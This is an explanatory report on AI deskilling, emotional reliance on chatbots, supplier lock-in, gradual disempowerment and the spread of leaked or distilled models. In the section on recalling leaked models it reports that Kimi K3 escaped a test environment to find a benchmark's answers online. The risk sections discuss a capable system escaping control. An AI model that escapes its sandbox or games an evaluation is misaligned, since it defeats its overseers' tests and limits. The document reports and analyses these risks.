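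A letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that doctors in Okumura's study found invasive cancer more than twice as often in the examinations without AI. The letter suggests that the AI's marks draw attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones. If so, doctors perform worse while using AI, even if they have lost no skill. Okumura and colleagues matched the two groups of patients instead of assigning them at random, so unrecorded differences between the patients might also explain the gap.

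### Learning with AI at school and at work

The evidence that AI can prevent people from acquiring a skill is stronger, because researchers have run randomised experiments. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) studied nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey over four 90-minute mathematics sessions. Some students practised with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, others used a tutoring version told to give hints instead of answers, and a control group had no AI. All then took an exam without AI.

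The ordinary chatbot raised grades on the practice problems by 48 per cent, and the tutoring version raised them by 127 per cent. In the exam, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17 per cent lower than the control group, who had practised alone. The tutoring version largely avoided this loss, but its users did not score measurably higher than the control group, so better practice grades did not lead to better exam results with either version.

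In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a similar experiment with 52 programmers through a research programme at the AI company Anthropic. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks using Trio, a software library new to them. Half could ask an AI assistant for help or for complete solutions. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a gap of about 15 percentage points, though Shen and Tamkin give it as 17 per cent. The AI group was not significantly faster. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors, which best test whether somebody can check an AI's code. This is probably because the other group had run into more errors and had to fix them.

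Scores varied widely with how people had used the assistant.

| How they used the AI | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% |
| Began with a few questions, then delegated everything | 4 | 35% |
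| Relied on it to find errors and check the code | 4 | 24% |

These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach. Those who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn, so the table doesn't prove that asking for explanations would have helped the others. In two pilot studies, a quarter to a third of the people in the group without AI used it anyway, which weakened the comparison. This may become a common problem as fewer people work without AI.

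*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) tested a skill that most adults already have. In the second of its three experiments, 585 people worked through fraction problems, some with help from GPT-5, and then did three more without it. Those who had used the AI solved 71 per cent of the last three, against 77 per cent for the others. Here too, participants chose how to use the AI. Those who said they had mainly asked it for answers solved 65 per cent, while those who had asked for hints solved 76 per cent, about the same as people with no AI.

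The session lasted about 15 minutes, which is too short for participants to forget how to do fractions. They had probably missed some practice on the harder problems, or were less willing to make an effort after getting quick answers. Either effect could pass within an hour. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Shen and Tamkin tested their participants again later. Longer follow-ups are rare, but in a 2025 trial, André Barcaui gave undergraduates a surprise test about six weeks after they had studied a topic. Those who had studied with ChatGPT still remembered less than those who had studied without it.

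### What happens to skills that people stop using

Research on forgetting gives some reason for optimism. In the 1880s the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus memorised lists of syllables, waited until he could no longer recite them, and learned them again. Relearning them took less work, so he had kept something he could not recall. A trainee who never learned to read a scan without AI does not have this advantage.

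Skills also fade at different rates. In 1998, Winfred Arthur and colleagues combined the results of many studies and found that people lost cognitive skills faster than physical ones, and lost more the longer they went without practice. Stephen Casner and colleagues found the same difference in airline pilots in 2014, when they put 16 of them in a Boeing 747 simulator and turned off the automation. Most could still control the aircraft and read its instruments well, even if they rarely flew by hand. They had more trouble keeping track of where they were, deciding what to do next and recognising a failed instrument.

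In a larger 2016 simulator study, Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann found that recent practice was a better predictor of how precisely pilots flew by hand than total experience was. This fits the idea that pilots can keep the skill with regular use, though it doesn't show how quickly a rusty pilot recovers. American rules require airline pilots to have made three take-offs and landings in the past 90 days, and those who fall behind have to requalify, which they can do in a simulator.

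If the same holds for AI, the remedy for deskilling is to resume practice. Van de Sande and colleagues propose scheduling work or simulation with the AI switched off, and keeping separate records of how doctors perform with and without it. Those records would help reveal deskilling sooner, since a hospital that tracks only AI-assisted results can't see a decline in unaided skill. If doctors resemble Casner's pilots, they will need to practise noticing problems and deciding what to do more than handling the instruments.

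No published AI study appears to have followed a skill through loss and recovery. To do that, researchers would have to test people's unaided skill before they start using AI, while they are using it, just after they stop, and several times over the following months. They would also need a comparison group that never used AI. The Norwegian trial included some of these tests, but not one of unaided skill during the period of AI use, and it had no separate comparison group. So nobody knows d, the rate of fading and repair in the stock equation, for deskilling.

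*The enrichment paradox* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which people who fall below a certain level of skill become irreversibly dependent on AI. Its predictions are uncertain because its forgetting rates, which differ by a factor of about 25 between fields, come from fitting the model to published results, including the Polish and Turkish ones. The Polish fall may not have been a loss of skill, and the Turkish students were still learning the mathematics, so they had not forgotten it. Neither result can show how fast people forget or that they could not relearn.

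### How lost skills could lead to further losses

Deskilling would compound if people who practise less became worse at checking the AI's work and then gave it even more to do. With fewer capable people left to teach beginners, the next generation could lack the skills too.

Some evidence suggests that people practise less. In a survey for *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), software developers said that when working with AI, they searched documentation less, stepped through code less to see what it did, and more often lost track of what their code was supposed to do. But they reported little change in how much they debugged or solved hard problems alone, the practice that matters most for checking code.

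Checking AI-written code and understanding it seem to affect each other. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) links incomplete checking to weaker understanding among professionals, and finds that seniority does not reliably protect against this. It also finds that developers can understand code through conventions they share with their team, which may slow the decline in understanding.

The evidence that weaker checking leads people to delegate more is limited. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed people three times. The share who saw AI as a normal tool for regular work rose from 19.0 to 65.2 per cent, while confidence in checking its answers to easy problems fell. The survey did not test skill, and people may have delegated more because the models had improved. People who notice a serious AI mistake may delegate less for a while.

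| Link | Evidence so far | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| AI use reduces practice | Developers' own reports, with little change in bug fixing | Records of what people actually do |
| Less practice weakens checking | Programmers who learned with AI did worst on finding errors | Tests of experienced people over months or years |
| Weaker checking leads to more delegation | Both changed over the same period in one survey | Evidence that one caused the other |
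| Fewer beginners lead to fewer experts | Follows from how professions train people | A measured shortage caused by AI |

Whether lost skills come back depends partly on hiring. Junior employees often learn by doing simple work that seniors then correct, and AI now does much of this work well. In 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford studied American payroll records and found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent since late 2022, relative to less exposed jobs. Employment of older workers in the same jobs had held steady or grown. Higher interest rates and cutbacks at technology companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic may explain part of the fall. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that chatbots had almost no effect on earnings or working hours in exposed occupations by the end of 2024. AI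 agents have become far more capable since both studies, so neither is a good guide to hiring today.

A fall in hiring would take years to become a shortage of experts. Suppose a profession takes on ten trainees a year and each needs ten years to become a specialist. If it takes on only five a year for five years, it will eventually have 25 fewer specialists than planned, but the shortage won't begin until ten years after the cut starts. Returning to ten trainees a year prevents further losses but doesn't replace the 25. To replace them, the profession has to train more people than usual, and it needs enough specialists to teach them. If the cut lasted long enough to reduce the number of teachers, each missing expert would make it harder to train new ones, and g in the stock equation would be above zero. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) calls the general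 problem of deciding when to act an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm, but acting early may lock in measures that don't work.

### Skills that people can afford to lose

Not every lost skill is a harm. Few people can extract a square root by hand, and hardly anyone suffers for it. Van de Sande and colleagues prefer the term "skill reallocation" because when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, clinicians practise that part less and can give more attention to the rest. A doctor who spends less effort scanning for small growths might spend more on exposing hidden parts of the bowel. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities people need when the AI is unavailable or wrong. That test is reasonable, but most professional skills will still be worth keeping for as long as people have to check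 what AI produces.

AI can also teach. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, Pardos and Bhandari (2024) gave 274 people mathematics problems with hints from ChatGPT, hints from human tutors or no hints. Those given ChatGPT's hints learned significantly more than those given none, and about as much as those given the tutors' hints. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later performed colonoscopies better on their own than those who had trained without it, but the study included only six doctors, too few to settle the matter. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, which combined five randomised trials, found that trainees detected more adenomas while using AI, and named their later performance without it as the priority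 for research.

A profession that abandons a skill can sometimes recover it. The US Naval Academy stopped requiring its students to learn navigation by the stars in the late 1990s, when satellite positioning seemed to have made it obsolete. It brought the subject back in 2015, partly because officers worried that an enemy could disable the satellites. By then, many younger officers had never learned it. But merchant navy officers had kept studying it to qualify for their licences, so textbooks, instruments and teachers were still available.

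## When does dependence on AI become hard to reverse?

Dependence on an AI system is the loss people suffer when the system goes away, and that loss lasts until they find a substitute. Merchant officers preserved the skill of navigating by the stars, but people who rely on AI may have no similar group to fall back on.

Dependence on AI becomes hard to reverse when people would lose a lot without it and the substitutes have disappeared or would take years to rebuild. How often someone uses AI is a poor guide to how much they depend on it. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe every evening can open a cookbook if it stops working, but someone who uses one twice a year to understand letters from the tax office may miss a deadline without it.

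### Emotional reliance on chatbots

In the best-known experiment on emotional reliance, researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. Questionnaires measured loneliness, time with other people, compulsive use and emotional dependence, which included distress at separation from the chatbot.

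The differences between the groups were small, about a tenth of a point or less on the five-point dependence scale. People who used either voice ended slightly less dependent than those who used text, after allowing for how long they talked, but this advantage faded with heavier use. Those who talked longest ended lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, even allowing for their scores at the start. However, participants chose how long to talk, so the experiment can't show that the extra time caused the difference.

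On average, participants became slightly less lonely over the four weeks and also spent less time with other people. Every group used a chatbot, so holidays or the season could explain both changes. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than the minimum, so the results are weak evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours. Fang and colleagues asked participants about separation but never took the chatbot away, so they did not measure how people coped without it.

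People can also grow more attached to a chatbot while liking it less. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports this pattern over four weeks in experiments with a chatbot that sought a relationship with its users.

Longer studies suggest that reliance could reinforce itself. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. The most intensive users at the start were the most likely to have continued, and they later used chatbots more for companionship. Those who had come for companionship later used them more intensively. People whose engagement stayed high reported lower well-being, mainly because they also spent less time with others in person. But people who already had few friends may simply have kept talking to chatbots,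 and nearly two-thirds of the original group did not answer the second survey. Many people can leave, since about a quarter of those who did answer had stopped using Character.AI.

*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. People who increased their social use of chatbots later felt lonelier, as measured by a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but their use did not significantly predict how connected they felt afterwards. The study therefore found evidence for both halves of a vicious circle, in which loneliness increases chatbot use and chatbot use increases loneliness, but the evidence for each half came from a different measure.

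The most direct test of dependence is to take the system away. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services for either one day or 14 days, chosen at random. The 14-day group became less lonely than the one-day group, by a tenth of a standard deviation, and met more people in person. Some said they had asked relatives or colleagues for help they would normally have sought from AI. The 14-day group's working hours did not change significantly, and its members were still less lonely two weeks after they regained access.

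The effect is small, but it is evidence against the idea that regular users can't cope without AI. The sample probably left out the most dependent people, because everyone in it had agreed to give up AI for $40 a week. About a fifth of those in the two-week group who finished the study broke the rules at least once. Zhao and colleagues also found that loneliness fell more among people who had used ChatGPT for longer, but minutes of use per day made no difference.

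Companion chatbots are not necessarily harder to give up than other pastimes. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a trial that assigned people to spend three weeks either chatting with Replika, a companion chatbot, or playing word games. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a check four weeks later found that the word games had been more habit-forming. But people who seek out a companion chatbot may respond differently from those assigned to use one.

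### The retirement of GPT-4o

Some people had sought out GPT-4o in that way. OpenAI launched it in May 2024 and, apart from rolling back the flattering update, kept it as ChatGPT's default model until 7 August 2025. It then switched everyone to GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o for most users. Users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying customers.

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English posts from the first nine days. About 13 per cent described dependence at work, such as a business built around the model's style, and 27 per cent described attachment to it as a companion. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people write for effect on social media, so these figures don't measure how common either reaction was among users. Culture seems to matter too, since *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025)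 found expressions of attachment in 78 per cent of Japanese posts from the first 48 hours and 38 per cent of English ones.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after two weeks' notice. OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day, but with ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users, that could mean several hundred thousand people. Small (2026) reported in *OpenAI Just Killed the ChatGPT Model* that more than 21,000 people signed a petition to keep the model, and that one woman told the BBC she was in tears over the "death" of her AI husband. Other users had prepared substitutes, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) described in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*. OpenAI kept an older version available to programmers but, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), removed the later one that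 ChatGPT users had known.

Withdrawing a harmful product can therefore also do harm. The grief in these accounts is real, but no one appears to have measured how long it lasted or how many people it seriously affected. Keeping the model would also have had drawbacks. Several of the lawsuits over suicides name GPT-4o, and OpenAI said that GPT-5 had reduced unhealthy emotional reliance.

Users' attachment also delayed the withdrawal of GPT-4o, which stayed in ChatGPT for 190 days after OpenAI first replaced it. If the model was harmful, that attachment delayed the repair. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that such attachment is in itself a safety problem, because users will oppose the removal of a model they are attached to.

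If a company waits for users' attachment to a model to fade, more users may become attached in the meantime. It makes more sense to stop new users from starting to use the model and help existing users move to another. *The GPT-4o Shock* recommends published schedules and a short period in which both the old and new models are available. If the old model puts people in immediate danger, even a short overlap may be too long.

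### Why companies stay with a supplier

Companies can become locked in to an AI supplier because switching is expensive. A company may have to rewrite its prompts, reconnect its software, test the new model on its own work and retrain staff. Suppose it pays $100,000 a year for one AI service and could get an equally good one for $80,000, but switching would cost $70,000. The savings would take three and a half years to cover that cost. If the company then builds more of its work around the old service and the switching cost doubles, the savings would take seven years to cover it. Few managers would plan that far ahead when models change every few months, so the company stays with the more expensive service.

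A supplier can make it easier or harder for customers to switch to another. Wu cites a 2002 study by Chen and Hitt, who found large differences in switching costs among online brokers. Customers who can take their data with them are in a stronger position when prices rise. When a supplier retires a model, its customers have to pay for a move they did not choose. OpenAI gives organisations a limited transition period, according to its *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*.

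To work without AI for a day, a company needs a manual fallback, which means people who know the task, up-to-date instructions and enough staff. Changing supplier doesn't provide these. A call centre where 20 people once handled 200 calls an hour might now have a chatbot and five people, who can handle 50. If the chatbot fails, three-quarters of callers get no answer, even if the five are as skilled as ever. Rehiring would take months. Managers have little reason to pay for spare staff while the chatbot works, so the fallback tends to disappear without anyone deciding to remove it.

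A second AI supplier is cheaper than spare staff, but it may fail at the same time as the first. If two services are each unavailable 1 per cent of the time, and their failures are unrelated, both will be down together for less than an hour a year. If both rely on a third company whose network is down 0.5 per cent of the time, they will be down together for at least 43 hours a year.

On 18 November 2025, Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for a large share of the world's websites, changed the permissions on one of its databases. The change doubled the size of a file used by a machine-learning system that detects bots. The file then exceeded a fixed limit, which crashed the software that routes traffic. ChatGPT and its competitor Claude both became unavailable to many users, so an office that kept Claude as a backup for ChatGPT could have lost both.

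The failure began at 11:20 UTC. Cloudflare's engineers first suspected an attack, then replaced the file with an earlier version. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, and everything was working by 17:06. During the outage, many customers who wanted to route their websites around Cloudflare could not log in to its control panel, because the login page relied on another Cloudflare service that was also down.

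The outage ended the same day and did most users little lasting harm, but the dependence it revealed remained. ChatGPT and Claude still shared a supplier, and an office with no other way of working was just as exposed to another outage. A short outage can even be useful if the people affected write down what stopped working and arrange a substitute before a longer one.

### Arthur's model of lock-in

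Individual switching costs don't explain why so many organisations end up with the same supplier, but W. Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) offers an explanation. In his model, a technology improves as more people adopt it, so each adoption makes the next more likely. An AI service might improve this way because its users supply feedback, other companies build tools for it and new employees already know it.

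Suppose companies choose between two AI services, A and B, one company at a time. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. Each company values its favourite at 10 and the other service at 8, and every earlier customer adds 0.5 to a service's value. If a and b are the numbers of customers so far, a company that prefers B compares

value of A = 8 + 0.5a

value of B = 10 + 0.5b

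and chooses A once a − b is greater than 4. When A is five customers ahead, even companies that prefer B choose A. From then on everyone chooses A, and its lead grows with each new customer. The same happens in reverse if B gets five ahead.

Until then, the lead goes up or down by one at random, like a tally of coin tosses. On average it takes 25 companies for one service to get five ahead, and each service has an equal chance of winning. Someone who knew every company's preferences but not their order of arrival could not predict the winner.

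The model also shows why early action is easier. The table gives the extra value B would have to offer to win over a company that already prefers B.

| A's lead in customers | Extra value B must offer |
|---|---|
| 4 | None, because the two are level |
| 5 | Just over 0.5 |
| 20 | Just over 8 |
| 100 | Just over 48 |

A small subsidy could have changed the outcome at the beginning, but it would have had no effect after a hundred customers. Arthur concluded that the economy can get stuck with an inferior technology that ordinary taxes and subsidies can't easily dislodge.

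Lock-in does not always follow. If earlier customers add nothing to a service's value, each company picks its favourite and the market splits about evenly. If customers make a service worse, for example by slowing it down, newcomers go to the less crowded one. The advantage of size may also stop growing. In the example, if only a service's first three customers improve it, it can gain at most 1.5 points, less than the 2 points by which companies prefer their favourite, so both services survive.

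In the model, each company also chooses once and can never switch, which is unrealistic for AI. Many suppliers accept requests in the format OpenAI popularized, so a programmer can sometimes change AI models by editing a few lines of code. A tool written for that format helps every supplier that accepts it, which weakens the leader's advantage. Lock-in is more likely where a service holds years of a customer's records, or where its rivals can't use the tools built around it.

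Users can also escape lock-in by switching together. *Path Dependence* gives the example of railways, where a track gauge is more valuable if connecting lines use it too. Much of the American South had a wider gauge than the rest of the country, and no railway could profitably change alone. In 1886 the southern companies agreed on a date and moved one rail on about 11,500 miles of track in two days. They had prepared for months and all wanted the change. Lock-in is harder to break if the dominant supplier profits from it and can resist.

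### Could a society lose its influence gradually?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the worry about dependence to whole societies, arguing that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and government without any AI system seizing power. People influence these institutions deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. But institutions also serve people out of need, since companies depend on workers and customers, and governments depend on taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI can replace people in most of these roles, that need weakens, and so does people's bargaining power.

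Governments that live on oil revenue instead of taxes tend to answer less to their citizens, which is some evidence that accountability depends on economic need. Kulveit and colleagues expect the same of governments that live on the profits of AI. Norway is a counterexample, since it became rich from oil and stayed democratic. This may be because it already had strong democratic institutions when it found the oil. Pensioners are another counterexample. They do little paid work but have great political influence in many countries because they vote. This suggests that formal rights can outlast economic need, at least while other people's work still supports the state.

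The argument also requires AI to replace human work much more completely than earlier machines did. Workers have received about 60 per cent of US national income for over a century, despite huge advances in machinery. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks, so people could move to others, but AI could learn those too. That is plausible for computer work but less clear for jobs such as nursing or teaching small children, where many customers may want a person.

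Competition is supposed to make handing decisions to AI hard to resist, since a company that insists on human decisions will lose to one that doesn't. Regulation can remove that pressure by binding every competitor. For example, airlines don't compete by flying large passenger jets with one pilot, because the rules require two. No authority can bind rival countries in this way, so the argument about competition is stronger for armies than for airlines. To remove the pressure on armies, governments would need agreements they could verify.

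Kulveit and colleagues do not expect the economy, culture and the state to keep one another in check. If AI takes most jobs, for instance, a government could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income. People could then buy what they need, but the danger would move from the economy to the state, because they would depend on a government that no longer needed them. Whether that is worse depends on how secure the payments are, because a right protected by courts and a constitution is harder to withdraw than a yearly grant.

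Kulveit and colleagues also point to the tobacco industry, which used its money for decades to influence politicians and public attitudes. But smoking fell from about 42 per cent of American adults in 1965 to about 12 per cent in 2022. Independent scientists, lawsuits, taxes and voters all contributed. The correction came too late for millions of smokers, and it relied on institutions in which people still held the important positions. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI would weaken those institutions before anyone used them to change course.

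People might also use AI to defend their influence, for example by asking it to explain a complicated law or expose a misleading campaign. Kulveit and colleagues answer that people can lose influence even if every AI system does what its user asks, because each user is responding to the same competitive pressures. This is the strongest part of their case, since it doesn't require anybody to make a mistake. Their claim that the loss would be permanent is weaker, because it depends on people not acting while they still can. Whether they act will depend largely on how fast the change happens. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking its speed through measures such as AI's share of the economy and the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI.

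### Decisive and accumulative risk

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a decline from which humanity can't recover. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes two ways AI might cause such a catastrophe. The decisive hypothesis is that it would happen abruptly, for example when an extremely capable system escapes control. The accumulative hypothesis is that smaller harms such as disinformation, cyberattacks and mass unemployment would gradually weaken society until an event it could once have survived causes a collapse.

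In Kasirzadeh's account, society becomes fragile and then collapses. Gradual disempowerment might involve no collapse, because an economy could grow quickly while people lost control of it.

An invented example shows how a society could reach the breaking point without warning. Suppose it can withstand a shock of size 10, but damage from AI lowers this limit by 1 each year. A shock of size 4 also arrives every year. The society withstands it for six years, because the limit is still at least 4. In the seventh year the limit falls to 3, and the same shock causes a collapse. If the society repaired 1 unit of damage a year, the limit would stay at 10 and it would not collapse. The hypothesis therefore depends on whether harms outpace repair, as with the stock of harm in the equation, and on whether there is a threshold beyond which repair fails.

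Kasirzadeh supports the hypothesis with a scenario set in 2040, in which manipulation, insecure devices, surveillance and unemployment reinforce one another. The scenario shows how these harms could connect, but it can't show how likely that is. Societies often repair themselves after a shock. After the 2008 financial crisis, for example, governments required banks to hold more capital. Many past disruptions also stayed separate.

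*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues for combining uninterrupted progress in AI with a gradual decline in human power. Uninterrupted progress is a particularly demanding assumption for a scenario of collapse, because AI needs chip factories, power stations and investors, which a collapsing society would struggle to provide. The disruption might slow AI progress before it destroyed other parts of society, although systems already in use could go on doing damage. Kasirzadeh does not specify where the critical thresholds lie, so nobody can yet tell whether a society is approaching one or only having temporary difficulties.

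## Can a leaked model or capability be recalled?

A leaked AI model passes the point of no return when somebody outside the company has a working copy of the weights. That point is easy to identify, whereas a society may not know when it is approaching other points of no return.

A company can block one user, one country or everybody from using a hosted model, because the model runs on the company's own servers. In June 2026 Anthropic blocked public access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in the same week it launched them. The US Commerce Department had barred foreign nationals and anyone outside the US from using them, according to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026). Fable 5 later became available again.

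Anyone with a copy of a model's files and enough computing power can run it without the company's servers, and every further copy works as well as the first. The company can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it. The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of its model Kimi K3 in late July 2026. In August, K3 drew scrutiny because it had escaped a test environment to find a benchmark's answers online (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Moonshot could train a better-behaved successor, but it couldn't change the copies of K3 that people had already downloaded.

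### Four ways a capability gets out

Companies often publish a model's weights, making it an open-weight model. Weights can also be stolen or leaked. In distillation, a rival trains a new model on a hosted model's answers, without access to its weights. Someone may also publish a discovery made with AI, such as a flaw in a security system, and readers can then use it without the model.

| Route | What someone can still revoke | What stays out |
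|---|---|---|
| Deliberate release | Official downloads, and hosting by companies that cooperate | Downloaded copies and the models people build from them |
| Theft or leak | The intruder's access, and copies on sites that obey removal requests | Copies in private or uncooperative hands |
| Distillation | The accounts that collect answers, and the new model while its owner only hosts it | Answers already collected, and the new model once its weights are public |
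| Publication of a discovery | Use of whatever the discovery endangers | The knowledge itself |

A company that releases weights can attach a licence. Moonshot's licence for an earlier model, Kimi K2, required businesses with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name. Moonshot can enforce such a term against a large business, but the term has little effect on an anonymous fraudster.

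A model's large size also gives some control over who can use it after a leak. The weights of K3 take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Few people own computers that can run a model that large, so most would have to rent servers from a company that could refuse them. This control doesn't extend to models small enough to run on people's own computers.

### The LLaMA leak

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, and offered the weights to researchers who applied. About a week later, someone posted a download link on the forum 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but people kept sharing the files through a peer-to-peer network, where downloaders supply one another and there is no central server to shut down.

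By mid-March, programmers had LLaMA running on laptops. Stanford researchers had also turned the smallest version into Alpaca, a model that follows instructions, for less than $600. They trained Meta's weights on answers from an OpenAI model, a method called distillation. Stanford soon closed its public demonstration, partly over safety concerns, but other people had already reproduced the model.

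Two US senators warned that the leak could help people produce spam, fraud and malware. There is little public evidence that it led to serious harm, although people who run a model privately leave few traces. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists Llama 2, which Meta published in July, as the next major release in its timeline. Llama 2 was better than the leaked model, and most businesses could use it for free. The leak therefore gave the public a model of the first Llama's quality about four and a half months early.

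### Altered copies of image models

People use open image models to make many of the sexual deepfakes that do lasting harm to the people shown in them. These models are often small enough to run on a home computer, and hobbyists adapt them, for example to reproduce one person's face. In 2025 Will Hawkins and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute found nearly 35,000 public model variants for making deepfakes of particular people, almost all of them women. These variants had been downloaded about 15 million times.

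Civitai, a popular site for sharing image models, banned models that depict real people in May 2025, under pressure from payment companies. By July, the news site 404 Media had found more than 5,000 of them on another site, Hugging Face, where users had re-uploaded them. Users also put a copy of an original model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, back on Hugging Face after Runway, the company that had published it, removed it in August 2024.

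Altered models are also hard to recognise. Retraining a model slightly, or blending it with another, changes the file's hash, so it no longer matches the original. In October 2022, intruders stole an image model from NovelAI, and hobbyists blended its weights into their own models. Anyone trying to remove the stolen model would have had to trace all of those models as well.

Taking down websites still helps, because many people who would use one won't install a model themselves. San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 "nudification" sites in 2024, and several of the sites went offline, though the models behind them remained available.

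### Learning from another company's model

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models without permission. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

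When Anthropic banned accounts, new ones took their place. It caught MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to that model within a day. Anthropic could not take back the answers that banned accounts had already received.

Anthropic competes with the accused companies and used the case to argue for limits on chip exports. It says it identified the companies from network and account records, but outsiders can't check this from what it has published. The number of exchanges also doesn't show how much those exchanges improved the new models.

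A second accusation followed in July, when the White House official Michael Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had distilled Fable 5 on a large scale (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). China said its AI industry had progressed independently (The News International, 2026, *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*). Outside researchers pointed to a lack of evidence (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

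Wallstreetcn's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼* quotes a reply from Randy Xia, who works at Moonshot. He joked that the company must have set a world record, since it released K3 only about two weeks after Fable's release on 1 July. The timing is a weaker defence than it sounds, because Fable 5 had first launched in the second week of June, before Anthropic blocked it, and a company can add another model's answers late in training.

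Distillation copies only what appears in a model's answers. If a hosted model refuses to help with hacking, a rival can't copy that ability from its answers. The Decoder suggested that this may explain why K3 was far behind the leading American models at exploiting software flaws. The comparison is uncertain, because NIST, the US standards agency, had results for K3 from only one benchmark of 41 tasks. The weakness also didn't last. On Moonshot's own hacking test, K3 solved 33.3 per cent of the tasks, and its successor solved 81 per cent three months later.

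### How the added harm changes over time

The harm people do with a leaked model can grow as copies spread and programmers build tools that make the model easier to use. The harm can also shrink as defenders fix the weaknesses that people exploit with it. The leak adds only part of the total harm, because some of the same people would eventually have used another model.

Suppose criminals make 100 attacks with a leaked model in the first month, and the number grows by 50% each month. Half the attacks succeed at first, but defences improve.

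| Month | Attacks | Share that succeed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| 2 | 150 | 40% | 60 |
| 3 | 225 | 30% | 68 |
| 4 | 338 | 20% | 68 |
| 5 | 506 | 10% | 51 |
| 6 | 759 | 5% | 38 |

If somebody publishes an equally capable model after three months, the leak will have added about 178 successful attacks. Later attacks don't count towards the leak's total because the criminals could have used the other model. If that model takes six months to appear, the leak adds about 334 attacks. If defences didn't improve, it would add about 1,039 in those six months.

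### The gap between open and closed models

The best evidence on how long a leak matters is the time open models take to catch up with closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured this lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached the open model's score on a general index. On 3 December 2026, the best open model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grew by a day each day because no better open model appeared. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

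Averaging the lag over time avoids the effect of choosing a particular day. The research group Epoch AI found that the lag on its own index has averaged four months since January 2026, up from three months in its October 2025 estimate.

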